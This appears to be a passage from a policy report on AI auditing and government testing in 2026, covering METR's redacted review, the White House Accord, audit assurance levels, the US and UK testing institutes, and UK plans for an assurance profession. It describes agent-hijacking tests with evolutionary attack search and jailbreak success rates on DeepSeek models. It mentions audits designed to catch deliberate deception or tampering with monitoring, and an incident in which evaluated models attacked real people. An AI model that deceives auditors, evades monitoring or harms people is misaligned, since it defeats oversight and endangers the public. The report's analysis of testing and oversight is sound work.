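Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and say whether they depended on redacted material, which they did. Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. In a statement on the redactions, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

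A reader can see the size of the estimated speed-up, its range, METR's caveats and a table of the important evidence METR could or could not discuss. Anyone with access to the released models can also test them. But the released models alone leave room to argue that the pace has not changed apart from one jump, and the case for a sustained acceleration depends on models that outsiders can't run. Readers also can't reconstruct the 80% figure, because most of the reasoning behind it is missing.

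Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR describes. This is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but it doesn't explain why a second qualified assessor, bound by the same confidentiality, should not review METR's reasoning. A second review would matter because METR's own team disagreed about parts of the evidence.

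### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to National Law Review, it describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator also checks them, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force and no penalties.

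The signatories had set no dates until December, when they agreed on some with the government's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The December list names SpaceX in place of xAI.

| Due by | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | To set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
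| 31 January 2027 | To adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and to try to convene independent directors to review compliance |

The companies will hire auditors a month before they must have the standards that auditors would normally check against. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so the audits will have the same weakness as those in Illinois, where companies choose their own commitments. The companies have committed to hiring an auditor, but there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

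The Accord does not define independence or specify what qualifies an auditor, which methods to use, or whether anyone will publish the results. It would allow a company to hire Tallow & Reed, the invented accounting firm that has never tested an AI model. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo and METR will examine some of OpenAI's methods for detecting misbehaviour, but neither has agreed to audit the company's controls as a whole.

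National Law Review considers such gaps understandable in a short voluntary agreement and notes a line in it that suggests eventually turning its steps into law. If lawmakers did that without adding criteria, they would repeat New York City's mistake of requiring audits without making sure the auditors are competent.

### Attempts at common rules

Evaluators have started to write the missing rules themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum terms for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. Such terms would help a reader compare an evaluator that needs permission to publish with one that does not, but the reader could not use them to judge whether the evaluator chose a good test.

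*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels rise as auditors rely less on what the company tells them.

| Level | Duration | What auditors could detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
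| AAL-2 | Months | Cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Years | Most concealment, and undisclosed major training runs | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It judges the top two levels not yet feasible. Its cost estimates, which are very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. The credits for the Hugging Face inquiry alone cost about as much as an entire AAL-1 audit, which suggests the estimates may already be too low for work that involves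 reading many agents' records.

The levels make the 2026 arrangements easier to compare. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, with internal data and interviews, look closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, but only for the question of acceleration. Transluce has six weeks at OpenAI, the length of an AAL-1 audit, but its task of examining the quality of the company's evaluations fits AAL-2 better. A single level for a whole company would hide these differences. The level also describes how deeply auditors looked, and a long audit with full access could still use a test that measures the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues separately require auditors to protect construct validity and to define their own metrics where the company's are poor.

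The paper also calls for a programme to accredit auditors, with certificates for particular specialties, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. The model is the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which such a system would probably favour over newcomers. The contributors also know from experience which kinds of access matter, and some of their proposals would cost those organisations money. At AAL-3, for instance, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit, which would presumably rule out $400,000 of free credits.

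Their reporting proposal would reduce the problem that Anthropic's redactions created. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full text. Someone other than METR and Anthropic's staff could then examine the reasoning behind the 80%, if the board or regulator had someone who could follow it.

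## Government testing institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom set up a public body to test frontier models in 2023, and the Biden administration created an American one. A government can hire its own testers, who don't rely on a developer for their salaries. METR's staff can study Anthropic's unreleased models because Anthropic invited them. Neither government body can order a company to change a model or withhold it, so their effect depends on the quality of their work and on whether anyone with power uses it.

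The British and American institutes both began as AI safety institutes and later changed their names. Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that "AI Security Institute" (AISI) better described a focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. According to the Hindustan Times article *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It recently became CAISSI. Given these priorities, neither institute is an obvious choice for judging whether a hiring audit or a lender's refusal notice is sound.

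### Budgets and staff

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. AISI has far more funding, though published comparisons differ. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put AISI's funding at "almost six times" CAISI's and its staff at more than three times the size. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's.

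Transformer puts the British institute's budget at almost six times CAISI's, while AP puts it at eight times. The ratios probably differ because they use different American figures. Transformer counts about $15 million for CAISI this year, adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund to the appropriation, while AP uses $10 million. Both ratios imply a similar British budget, a little under $90 million by Transformer's and $80 million by AP's.

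DSIT (2026), the British science department that houses AISI, reports that the institute has more than 100 technical staff, has tested over 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. In October the government announced another £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The announcement doesn't specify the period this money covers, so it can't simply be added to an annual budget.

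Testing modern AI agents is expensive even without counting salaries. The model credits for the Hugging Face inquiry would have cost 4% of CAISSI's annual appropriation.

### Hiring people who could earn more elsewhere

CAISSI recruits under direct-hire authority, which lets a federal agency hire without the usual ranking of applicants. A job notice from NIST, its parent agency, cites a "severe shortage of candidates" as the reason. The recruit will design and run evaluations of American and foreign systems, build the software for them, track the progress of AI and brief officials. Applicants need at least a year of specialised experience in machine learning or software engineering, and education cannot substitute for it. Europe's code of practice, by contrast, lists a PhD among its signs of a suitable evaluator. Only the higher of the two grades requires experience in designing research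 methods, so an engineer could qualify for the lower grade without ever having examined whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in July that the experts CAISSI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants talented people to come for "tours of duty". So far, pay seems to limit the number of experts a government can hire more than their quality. Transformer describes CAISSI's technical staff as widely thought to be among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI.

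Short tours bring in recent knowledge of how the leading companies work, but someone who expects to return to industry has a reason not to offend a future employer. NIST requires recruits to file a confidential financial disclosure, which can reveal that they own shares in an AI company but not that they hope to work there.

Past employment has also become a political problem. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. Few people outside the leading companies have tested their most capable models, so excluding people who have worked at a disfavoured company shrinks a pool of candidates that NIST already considers too small.

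### What a public tester can do

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, asked AP what role government testing plays if companies evaluate themselves and also hire outsiders. One role is to check a company's tests without being paid by that company. In a March briefing, NIST (2026) described CAISSI's agreements with three frontier developers. The agreements give the centre privileged access to models before and after release, and waive the terms of service so that its staff can try to break the safeguards. An ordinary customer who did that could lose their account. If CAISSI examined the earlier chemistry model under such an agreement, its staff could attack the safeguards directly instead of relying on the developer's description of them.

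AISI has more public results from this kind of work. Transformer reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISSI. But CAISSI's agreements provide for confidential sharing of results, so the documentation may omit weaknesses that CAISSI reported and the companies fixed.

Government testers can also use knowledge that private evaluators are not allowed to see. CAISI chairs a task force that includes the National Security Agency, the Department of Energy and the military. In the chemistry case, weapons specialists may know which step usually defeats an amateur. A question about that step would measure danger better than a graduate exam does, but a private firm without security clearances could not write such a question and might not be allowed to read it.

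Some of CAISSI's work depends more on engineering skill than on secret information. To test agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants malicious instructions in material that an AI agent will read, its staff built a replica of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They also built an evolutionary search for attacks, which tries many variants, keeps the ones that work best and varies those again. The effort the search takes to succeed indicates how hard a model is to break. CAISSI says that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt. The chatbot vendor's list of 1,000 fixed requests had the same weakness.

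A government can also examine a developer that has not asked for an assessment, which a private assessor who works by invitation would not do unless someone else paid for it. In autumn 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on leading American models. When testers used a common technique for getting past safeguards, that model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

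### From published assessments to silence

The DeepSeek assessment also shows how officials can claim more than a test supports. Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates", but CAISI's report, as quoted in MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, warned that its measurements had known limitations. It also disclaimed any assertion that one model was superior to another "on any specific task or in general". The press release stated that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones, but the supporting evidence was that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best. Readers could notice these discrepancies because the centre had published its findings.

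CAISSI stopped publishing its model assessments in June 2026. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to halt publication while agencies carried out President Trump's executive order of 2 June on testing advanced models. A month earlier, White House officials had made the centre take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. Congress began asking about the halt in August, and AP reported in November that the centre was still not publishing its assessments. NIST has kept issuing guidance on testing methods, including November's draft on uplift.

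AP also reports, citing two anonymous former officials, that a White House office asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money. Both could happen at once, so it is important to publish the methods and scores, which give readers some way to notice if someone has softened the conclusions.

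The problem predates this administration. In October 2024 about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems in a separate NIST programme and found 139 new ways around their safeguards. NIST never published the completed report. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says that people familiar with the matter blamed a wish to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden as well. Participants had reportedly also found some categories in NIST's own risk framework too vague to use, and that flaw stayed out of public view too.

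AISI is part of a government department, so British ministers have power over it too, but its publication record is better. It has published a report on trends in frontier AI and released Inspect, a free testing platform that evaluators elsewhere use. It also published its study of the incident in which models it was evaluating attacked real people, a finding that embarrassed both the institute and the developers.

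AISI's independence is vulnerable in a different way, because companies can withdraw the access they give it. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that developers respect the institute, adding, "That is why it has early access", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. AISI has published unwelcome findings about Anthropic's models and still tests them, but outsiders cannot know whether it has ever toned down a report to keep a developer cooperative.

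### Whether anyone acts on the findings

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI's expertise should have mattered here if anywhere, because the centre is part of the department and its staff had apparently tested one of the models days earlier.

Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence. It describes a contest among people close to the president, including the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and the former AI adviser David Sacks. It cites a Politico list of officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, which includes nobody from CAISSI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday. The Treasury secretary and the chief of staff later pressed the Commerce Department to reopen access.

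This account shows who took part in the discussions, but not necessarily what persuaded them. Officials could have read a CAISI briefing without inviting its author, and Fall had reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. Because publication was halted, outsiders cannot determine whether the test results influenced the decision. The block may have been justified if the tests found that the model gave attackers a serious new advantage, but if they found little, officials acted for other reasons. Anthropic's customers had to accept the decision without knowing what the tests had found.

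In Britain, it is easier to trace how findings inform decisions. On 29 November, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), briefed the prime minister on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which the government published the next day. They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham quoted that passage to a parliamentary committee, including the uncertainty, and said the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point.

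10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that Burnham is setting up a cabinet committee on AI and that AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. The letter may not have caused these steps, since Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend.

AISI can test models but cannot forbid them. In May the MP Anneliese Dodds, arguing for compulsory vetting, told the Commons in an exchange on Westminster Brief that AISI's analysis of models before release had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. The example shows the limits of AISI's powers, but it doesn't show that its tests were poor, because a test for help with weapons would not reveal how a model handles images of people.

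### What Congress has proposed

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish CAISSI in law and rename it again. The House science committee approved the bill 29 to 0 in June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called its funding "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. Transformer points to a House rule that ties such bills to a spending ceiling, currently $20 million for the centre.

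| Proposal | Amount per year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Current appropriation | $10 million | The same for three fiscal years |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million, 2027 to 2032 | Through committee in June 2026 |
| Obernolte's amendment | $100 million | Withdrawn |
| Wider House AI bill | $100 million, 2027 to 2029 | Sponsors hope for a vote before 3 January 2027 |

The last row comes from a 2026 report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*. The wider bill has met opposition because it would also override many state AI laws, which could affect the audit rules in Illinois and California. Only the $100 million proposals would bring the centre's funding level with AISI's present budget. All three proposals would only authorise the money, and Congress would have to appropriate it separately.

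The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) lets the Commerce Department pay up to 15 experts outside the normal federal scales, though no more than the vice president earns. Obernolte offered an amendment to lift the limit of 15 but withdrew it. The committee added to the centre's duties, including work on standards for AI agents, explainability research and the automation of AI research. With more work and a fixed number of well-paid posts, the centre will probably have to leave some of the work to people with less experience.

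The bill would give the director more influence, with a seat in any White House process on AI policy and the power to send assessments straight to the National Security Council. In June, that seat would have entitled Fall to join the discussions. The bill does less for independence. It lets the director publish evaluations but does not require it. It also gives the director no fixed term or protection against dismissal, so a director could lose the job as quickly as Burns did.

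Its confidentiality clause would prevent information that a company supplies from becoming public without the company's consent, and would bar federal, state and local governments from using it to regulate the related activity. This should encourage companies to share more, but it would make CAISSI's work harder to use. For example, if a developer gave CAISSI records showing that its chemistry test was badly run, the Illinois Attorney General apparently could not use those records in a case against the developer. It is less clear whether the clause covers results that CAISSI's staff produce themselves.

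Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have proposed giving stronger testing powers to the NSA. Their American AI Security Act would require developers to give the agency access to covered models for a 30-day review, which it could extend by 30 days. Release would generally depend on following the agency's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and clearances to do these reviews. The NSA's findings would affect whether models are released, but an intelligence agency is much less likely than a civilian centre to let outsiders check its methods.

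Testing institutes have good reason to keep some details of their tests secret. AP compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars and share the data with the public. Crash data doesn't help anyone cause a crash, but publishing a working attack on a model's safeguards would help other attackers. That is a reason to withhold the attack, and sometimes the questions. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the score, the margin of error, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on, which an outside assessor would need first.

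## The United Kingdom's plan for an AI assurance profession

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most advanced models, but most British organisations that want an outsider to check an AI system have to hire a private firm. In September 2025 the UK government published its roadmap for improving these firms' work. The government chose to start by supporting a profession for the people who do the checks, with its own code of ethics, agreed skills and, eventually, certificates or a register.

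### A market in which buyers cannot see quality

The government counted 524 companies selling AI assurance. They employed an estimated 12,500 people and added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Only around 80 companies specialise in AI assurance, according to *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study based on interviews with 15 practitioners and experts.

The government thinks the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if it removes barriers to AI adoption, which would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. In a statement published by BCS, the British professional body for IT, Sue Daley of the technology trade association techUK has spoken of sixfold growth over a decade, which would bring the market to about a third of the government's figure.

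The UK government described the quality of AI assurance services as unclear, and cited a World Privacy Forum report finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

When buyers cannot tell careful AI testing from careless testing, careful firms can end up leaving the market. Suppose a hospital wants a firm to test a chatbot that advises patients. A careful test costs the firm £60,000 to carry out and is worth £80,000 to the hospital. A careless one costs £10,000 and is worth nothing, but the two reports look alike. If the hospital believes that half the firms are careful, it will pay no more than £40,000. Careful firms cannot work at that price, so they leave, and the hospital can hire only careless ones. Economists call this adverse selection. A mark of quality that buyers could trust would prevent it.

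### Three routes to a mark of quality

The government compared three such marks, for people, procedures and firms.

| Route | What someone checks | What it needs first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | A person's knowledge, skills and experience | Agreed skills, training and qualifications | The boundaries of the profession are unclear |
| Process certification | A procedure, such as a bias audit | A technical standard for that procedure | Slow, expensive and hard to update |
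| Accreditation | A firm's competence, impartiality and consistency | Standards to assess the firm against | Few suitable standards exist |

The government treats certification of a person as a way to develop expertise in a subject, while registration assesses the skills and experience someone already has against professional standards. The hospital might learn from a certificate that its tester had completed a course on evaluating chatbots, and would learn from a register that a professional authority had reviewed the tester's record.

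The model for this route is the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets a common standard of competence for cybersecurity workers and defines specialisms so that employers can find people with the right skills. The comparison is encouraging, but when the Council began work in 2021, employers already recognised long-established security qualifications such as CISSP. People who want to become AI auditors can take courses in related subjects, but the government found no clear and accessible route into the work. A new professional body would have to define the subject and organise its practitioners at the same time.

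With process certification, the hospital would know that a firm tests for bias in a standard way, whoever does the testing. BSI, the British standards body, already sells a service that tests algorithms and datasets, and it uses the international standard ISO/IEC 24027 to make its bias measurements consistent. The government bases its warning on Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. Approval took six months to a year on average, according to a survey the government cites, and the cost put off many firms.

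That comparison may overstate the burden, because an assurance firm could use one certified procedure for many clients. But the firm would need new approval for each substantial change. If it revised its chatbot test every six months and each approval took nine months, it would never hold a certificate for its current test. The government also worried that certifying a procedure could suggest that experts agree on it when they do not. Technical guidance carries the same risk of premature standardisation.

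If the firm were accredited, the hospital would know that UKAS, the national accreditation body, had found it competent. The government thought it would be hard to write general requirements for firms that offer such different services. It therefore thought that having accredited certifiers certify firms' management systems was probably the most feasible way to improve the firms in the near term.

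The government concluded that the market was too immature for the second and third routes to deliver their full benefits, and that professionalisation had the most potential for now. But its objection to process certification also applies to certifying people, because an examiner who marks a candidate's bias audit needs to know what a good bias audit looks like. The government partly recognised this, since it thought it too early for a regulator or a professional standard and asked for a code and a skills framework first.

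### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, is an example of what a certificate can establish without an agreed test. To be certified, an organisation must have a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, monitor the results and correct problems.

A certification body first reviews the organisation's documents and readiness, then examines whether staff follow the system in practice. An organisation that passes receives a certificate, usually for three years, with shorter checks each year in between. An auditor visiting the chatbot's maker might ask for its procedure for testing a new version, then pick a recent release and look for the test records. The auditor would not normally send the chatbot any questions.

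ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to the certification bodies. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. A certifier has to define the competence its staff need, and its audit teams need to understand AI systems and their risks as well as auditing. UKAS would check the certifier, the certifier checks the chatbot's maker, and the maker tests the chatbot. When the government published its roadmap, UKAS was still piloting accreditation for certifiers that use ISO/IEC 42001.

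An accredited certifier with competent auditors is more likely to notice that a company has no testing plan or ignores its own results. But a certified assurance firm could still report a margin of error of 4 points for every client when the correct figure was 14.

### The consortium and its first six months

The government launched its AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* reported the launch alongside a £200 million fund to help businesses adopt AI. Trust in AI is also meant to encourage adoption. BCS leads the consortium, which has an initial term of one year, and the technologist Emma McGuigan chairs it.

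The other founding members are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Chartered Quality Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute (which researches the effects of AI on society), the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the standards specialist Adam Leon Smith. techUK leads a separate advisory group for industry. AISI, the government's main source of expertise in testing models, is not a core member.

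The consortium's plan, as BCS describes it, has five parts.

| Work | Due in the first year |
|---|---|
| Skills | A framework of skills and competencies for assurance professionals |
| Ethics | A voluntary code of ethics and a process for registration |
| Information access | Requirements for the information that assessors need |
| Data standards | Recommendations on which standards to adopt and how to fit with other countries' rules |
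| Building the profession | Recommendations on growth and on the path to formal recognition |

Registration comes earlier here than in the roadmap, where the consortium was to produce the code and the skills framework before working towards a certification or registration scheme. A register of people who promise to follow a code is quicker to create than a register of people whose ability has been tested. The hospital may not notice the difference, so the register should be clearly labelled as one kind or the other.

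The work on information access could help even if methods remain unsettled. Assurance firms told the government that clients often withhold information they need, sometimes to protect trade secrets and sometimes because nobody has settled what an assessor should see. The government's list of such information ranges from documents about how a company manages a system to the model's parameters. For the hospital's chatbot, an agreed list might require the exact version in use, the test questions, the answers and any instructions the maker had added. Assessors could then refer to the list instead of negotiating access from scratch. But the guidance would be voluntary, so a maker could still refuse.

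The consortium appears to have published none of its five products by early December 2026. techUK's *One year on* (2026), written for an event on 28 September, described the code, the skills framework and the information map as underway, and still listed the lack of an agreed competency framework and a professional body among the sector's problems. On 1 December, techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* called delivery of the roadmap "well underway" but named no finished document from the consortium. This is not surprising six months into a one-year term, but outsiders cannot yet judge whether the framework will test for real skill.

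Some members also have a stake in the outcome. BCS wants AI practitioners to have to register with a professional body, ideally with chartered status, and it already runs professional registration for IT workers. In *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance*, BCS says its recommendations feature throughout the roadmap. BSI sells assurance services, and UKAS would have more organisations to accredit. Few others have run a register or an accreditation scheme, so their experience is a good reason to include them, but their stake is a reason to be careful when they advise on whether Britain needs more credentials. The Ada Lovelace Institute sells no credentials, so it has an important role as a check on these members.

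### Whether the policy outlived the government that wrote it

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had written the roadmap and convened the consortium. The government's website now marks the roadmap as a publication of the Starmer government, but the label doesn't mean the roadmap has been withdrawn.

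Kanishka Narayan, the minister who launched the consortium, kept responsibility for AI and gained the right to attend cabinet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*). Responsibility for assurance is less clear. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moves AI strategy and AISI to the Cabinet Office but does not assign AI assurance by name to any department. Penketh reported in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that BCS was still waiting to hear where the consortium would sit at the time of the reshuffle.

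The new government's public statements have focused mostly on AISI and the most advanced models. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised that AISI would take a significant role in technical standards. According to 10 Downing Street, Burnham wants an international agreement that lets independent experts check how developers manage risks, and has offered AISI's help with evaluating models. Such an agreement would increase the need for competent assessors, but mainly to assess a handful of companies, and it would not help the hospital.

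The policy therefore appears to continue, with no sign of cancellation but no prominent new commitment. Funding for measurement is more secure. NPL's contract to run a new Centre for AI Measurement is worth £10.5 million before tax, according to a notice on Find a Tender (2026), the government's procurement site. The centre will research good practice and performance measures for AI systems, especially highly capable ones, and help firms validate assurance products. NPL calls the centre a cornerstone of the £11 million innovation fund announced in the roadmap.

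### Credentials before agreed methods

Emma Logan, the deputy president of BCS, made the case for a profession at a conference in Edinburgh in September. Logan argued that doctors, lawyers and engineers have qualifications, codes and oversight because society learned "sometimes painfully" what happens without them. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) also reports that Logan conceded that people use the term "assurance" in different ways and that career routes are still developing. Four in five BCS members in a recent survey wanted recognised ethical training or certification in AI, though people who join a professional body probably value credentials more than most.

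The comparison with doctors omits a legal difference. A British hospital can't appoint an unregistered doctor, but it could hire an unregistered assessor to test its chatbot, and no general British law requires it to hire an assessor at all. Careless firms could ignore a voluntary register, but it would still help if large buyers insisted on registered assessors. techUK reports that investors, insurers and procurement teams increasingly ask for evidence of assurance. Groves and colleagues' interviewees expected regulation and market pressure to be the main forces behind a profession.

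A credential also has to separate good assessors from bad ones, and the hospital example shows how well. Suppose 50 of 100 assessors are competent, and an easy exam passes 90% of the competent assessors and 60% of the others. It certifies 45 competent people and 30 incompetent ones, so 60% of certificate holders are competent. The hospital would pay up to £48,000 for a test by one of them, which is less than the £60,000 that a careful test costs. A stricter exam that passed only 20% of the incompetent assessors would raise the competent share to 82% and the price to about £65,000, enough for careful firms to stay in business. If the hospital overestimated the easy exam, it would be worse off than with no certificate, because it would pay more for a test that is often worthless.

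To set the stricter exam, examiners have to agree on what incompetent assessors get wrong. They could already agree on some mistakes, such as treating ten answers to the same question as ten independent results, or failing to report whether a model's safeguards were on. Specialists still disagree on other matters, such as how hard to try to draw out a model's abilities or which measure of an explanation to trust, so an exam on those would reward candidates for learning the examiners' preferred method.

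Groves and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners do not agree on best practice, but argue that this should not delay the use of assurance. They call for institutions that can learn and adjust. That argument is persuasive for a code of ethics, because assessors can disclose conflicts of interest and admit the limits of their competence whatever tests they use. It is weaker for a professional title, because people who have paid for a qualification will resist changes that devalue it, and training companies will have built courses around it.

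A general title would also mislead, because someone trained to audit a bank's lending model may know little about medical chatbots. Groves and colleagues therefore recommend certificates in separate modules. The government suggested auditing as the first specialism because it is relatively mature, and in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, techUK also expects auditing to come first. But Groves and colleagues found that practitioners disagreed even about what an "audit" is. Some, particularly from finance, wanted to reserve the word for work with defined standards and consequences, while others used it as shorthand.

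Certification would not change who pays assessors either. The government uses "third-party" for outside firms that clients hire. Groves and colleagues use it only for assessors with no contract with the organisation they examine, so they would call those firms second-party. A certified assessor who needs next year's contract has the same reason to be lenient as an uncertified one, unless clients or colleagues report lenient members and the professional body can discipline them.

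*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes starting with firms in one demanding part of the market. AISI would help set assurance requirements for areas such as critical infrastructure, and UKAS would certify the firms that meet them. This is close to the accreditation route that the government postponed. It has an advantage over a general profession because officials would define competence for a known job and the government could be the first customer. Firms could also lower their costs by sharing Inspect, AISI's free testing software. However, the proposal would widen AISI's remit and take up the time of its technical staff, whom Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching.

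The timetable adds to the risk because the first certificate holders could qualify up to three years before the Centre for AI Measurement finishes its research on how to measure AI systems. The consortium's skills framework is due by about the middle of 2027, and certificates could follow immediately, while the centre's contract runs until March 2030, according to Find a Tender. The risk would be smaller if certificates expired after two or three years and renewal required an exam on the methods that had changed. The hospital would then know what its assessor had studied and how recently.

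## The skills needed to judge an evaluation in different settings

Before anyone can certify AI assessors, someone has to settle what an assessor should know, and part of the answer depends on what the assessor is judging. Suppose a vendor reports that its AI system had no failures in 200 tests. Statisticians have a shortcut for such results, called the rule of three. When independent tests produce no failures, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is roughly:

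upper limit = 3 ÷ number of tests

If a system passes all 200 of its tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 1.5%. A system that really failed 1.5% of the time would still pass all 200 tests about one time in 20 (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 10,000 uses a day, it would fail about 150 times each day. To lower the limit to 0.1%, a vendor would need 3,000 tests without a failure.

Any competent assessor should be able to do this arithmetic. But it assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, and checking the second assumption takes different knowledge for a hospital triage tool, a hiring tool and a cyber-attack test of a frontier model.

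### The same result in three settings

The triage tool sorts emergency patients by urgency, and it fails when it tells a seriously ill person to wait. If 20 of the 200 test patients were seriously ill, the other 180 provide no evidence about this failure, and the upper limit for missed emergencies is about 14%. A statistician would think to ask how many patients were seriously ill, but asking which illnesses they had takes clinical knowledge. For example, a heart attack in an older or diabetic patient may cause breathlessness without chest pain. If all 20 had textbook symptoms, the test doesn't show how the tool treats patients without them. The assessor has to compare the test patients with the hospital's case mix, the range of patients and illnesses it sees.

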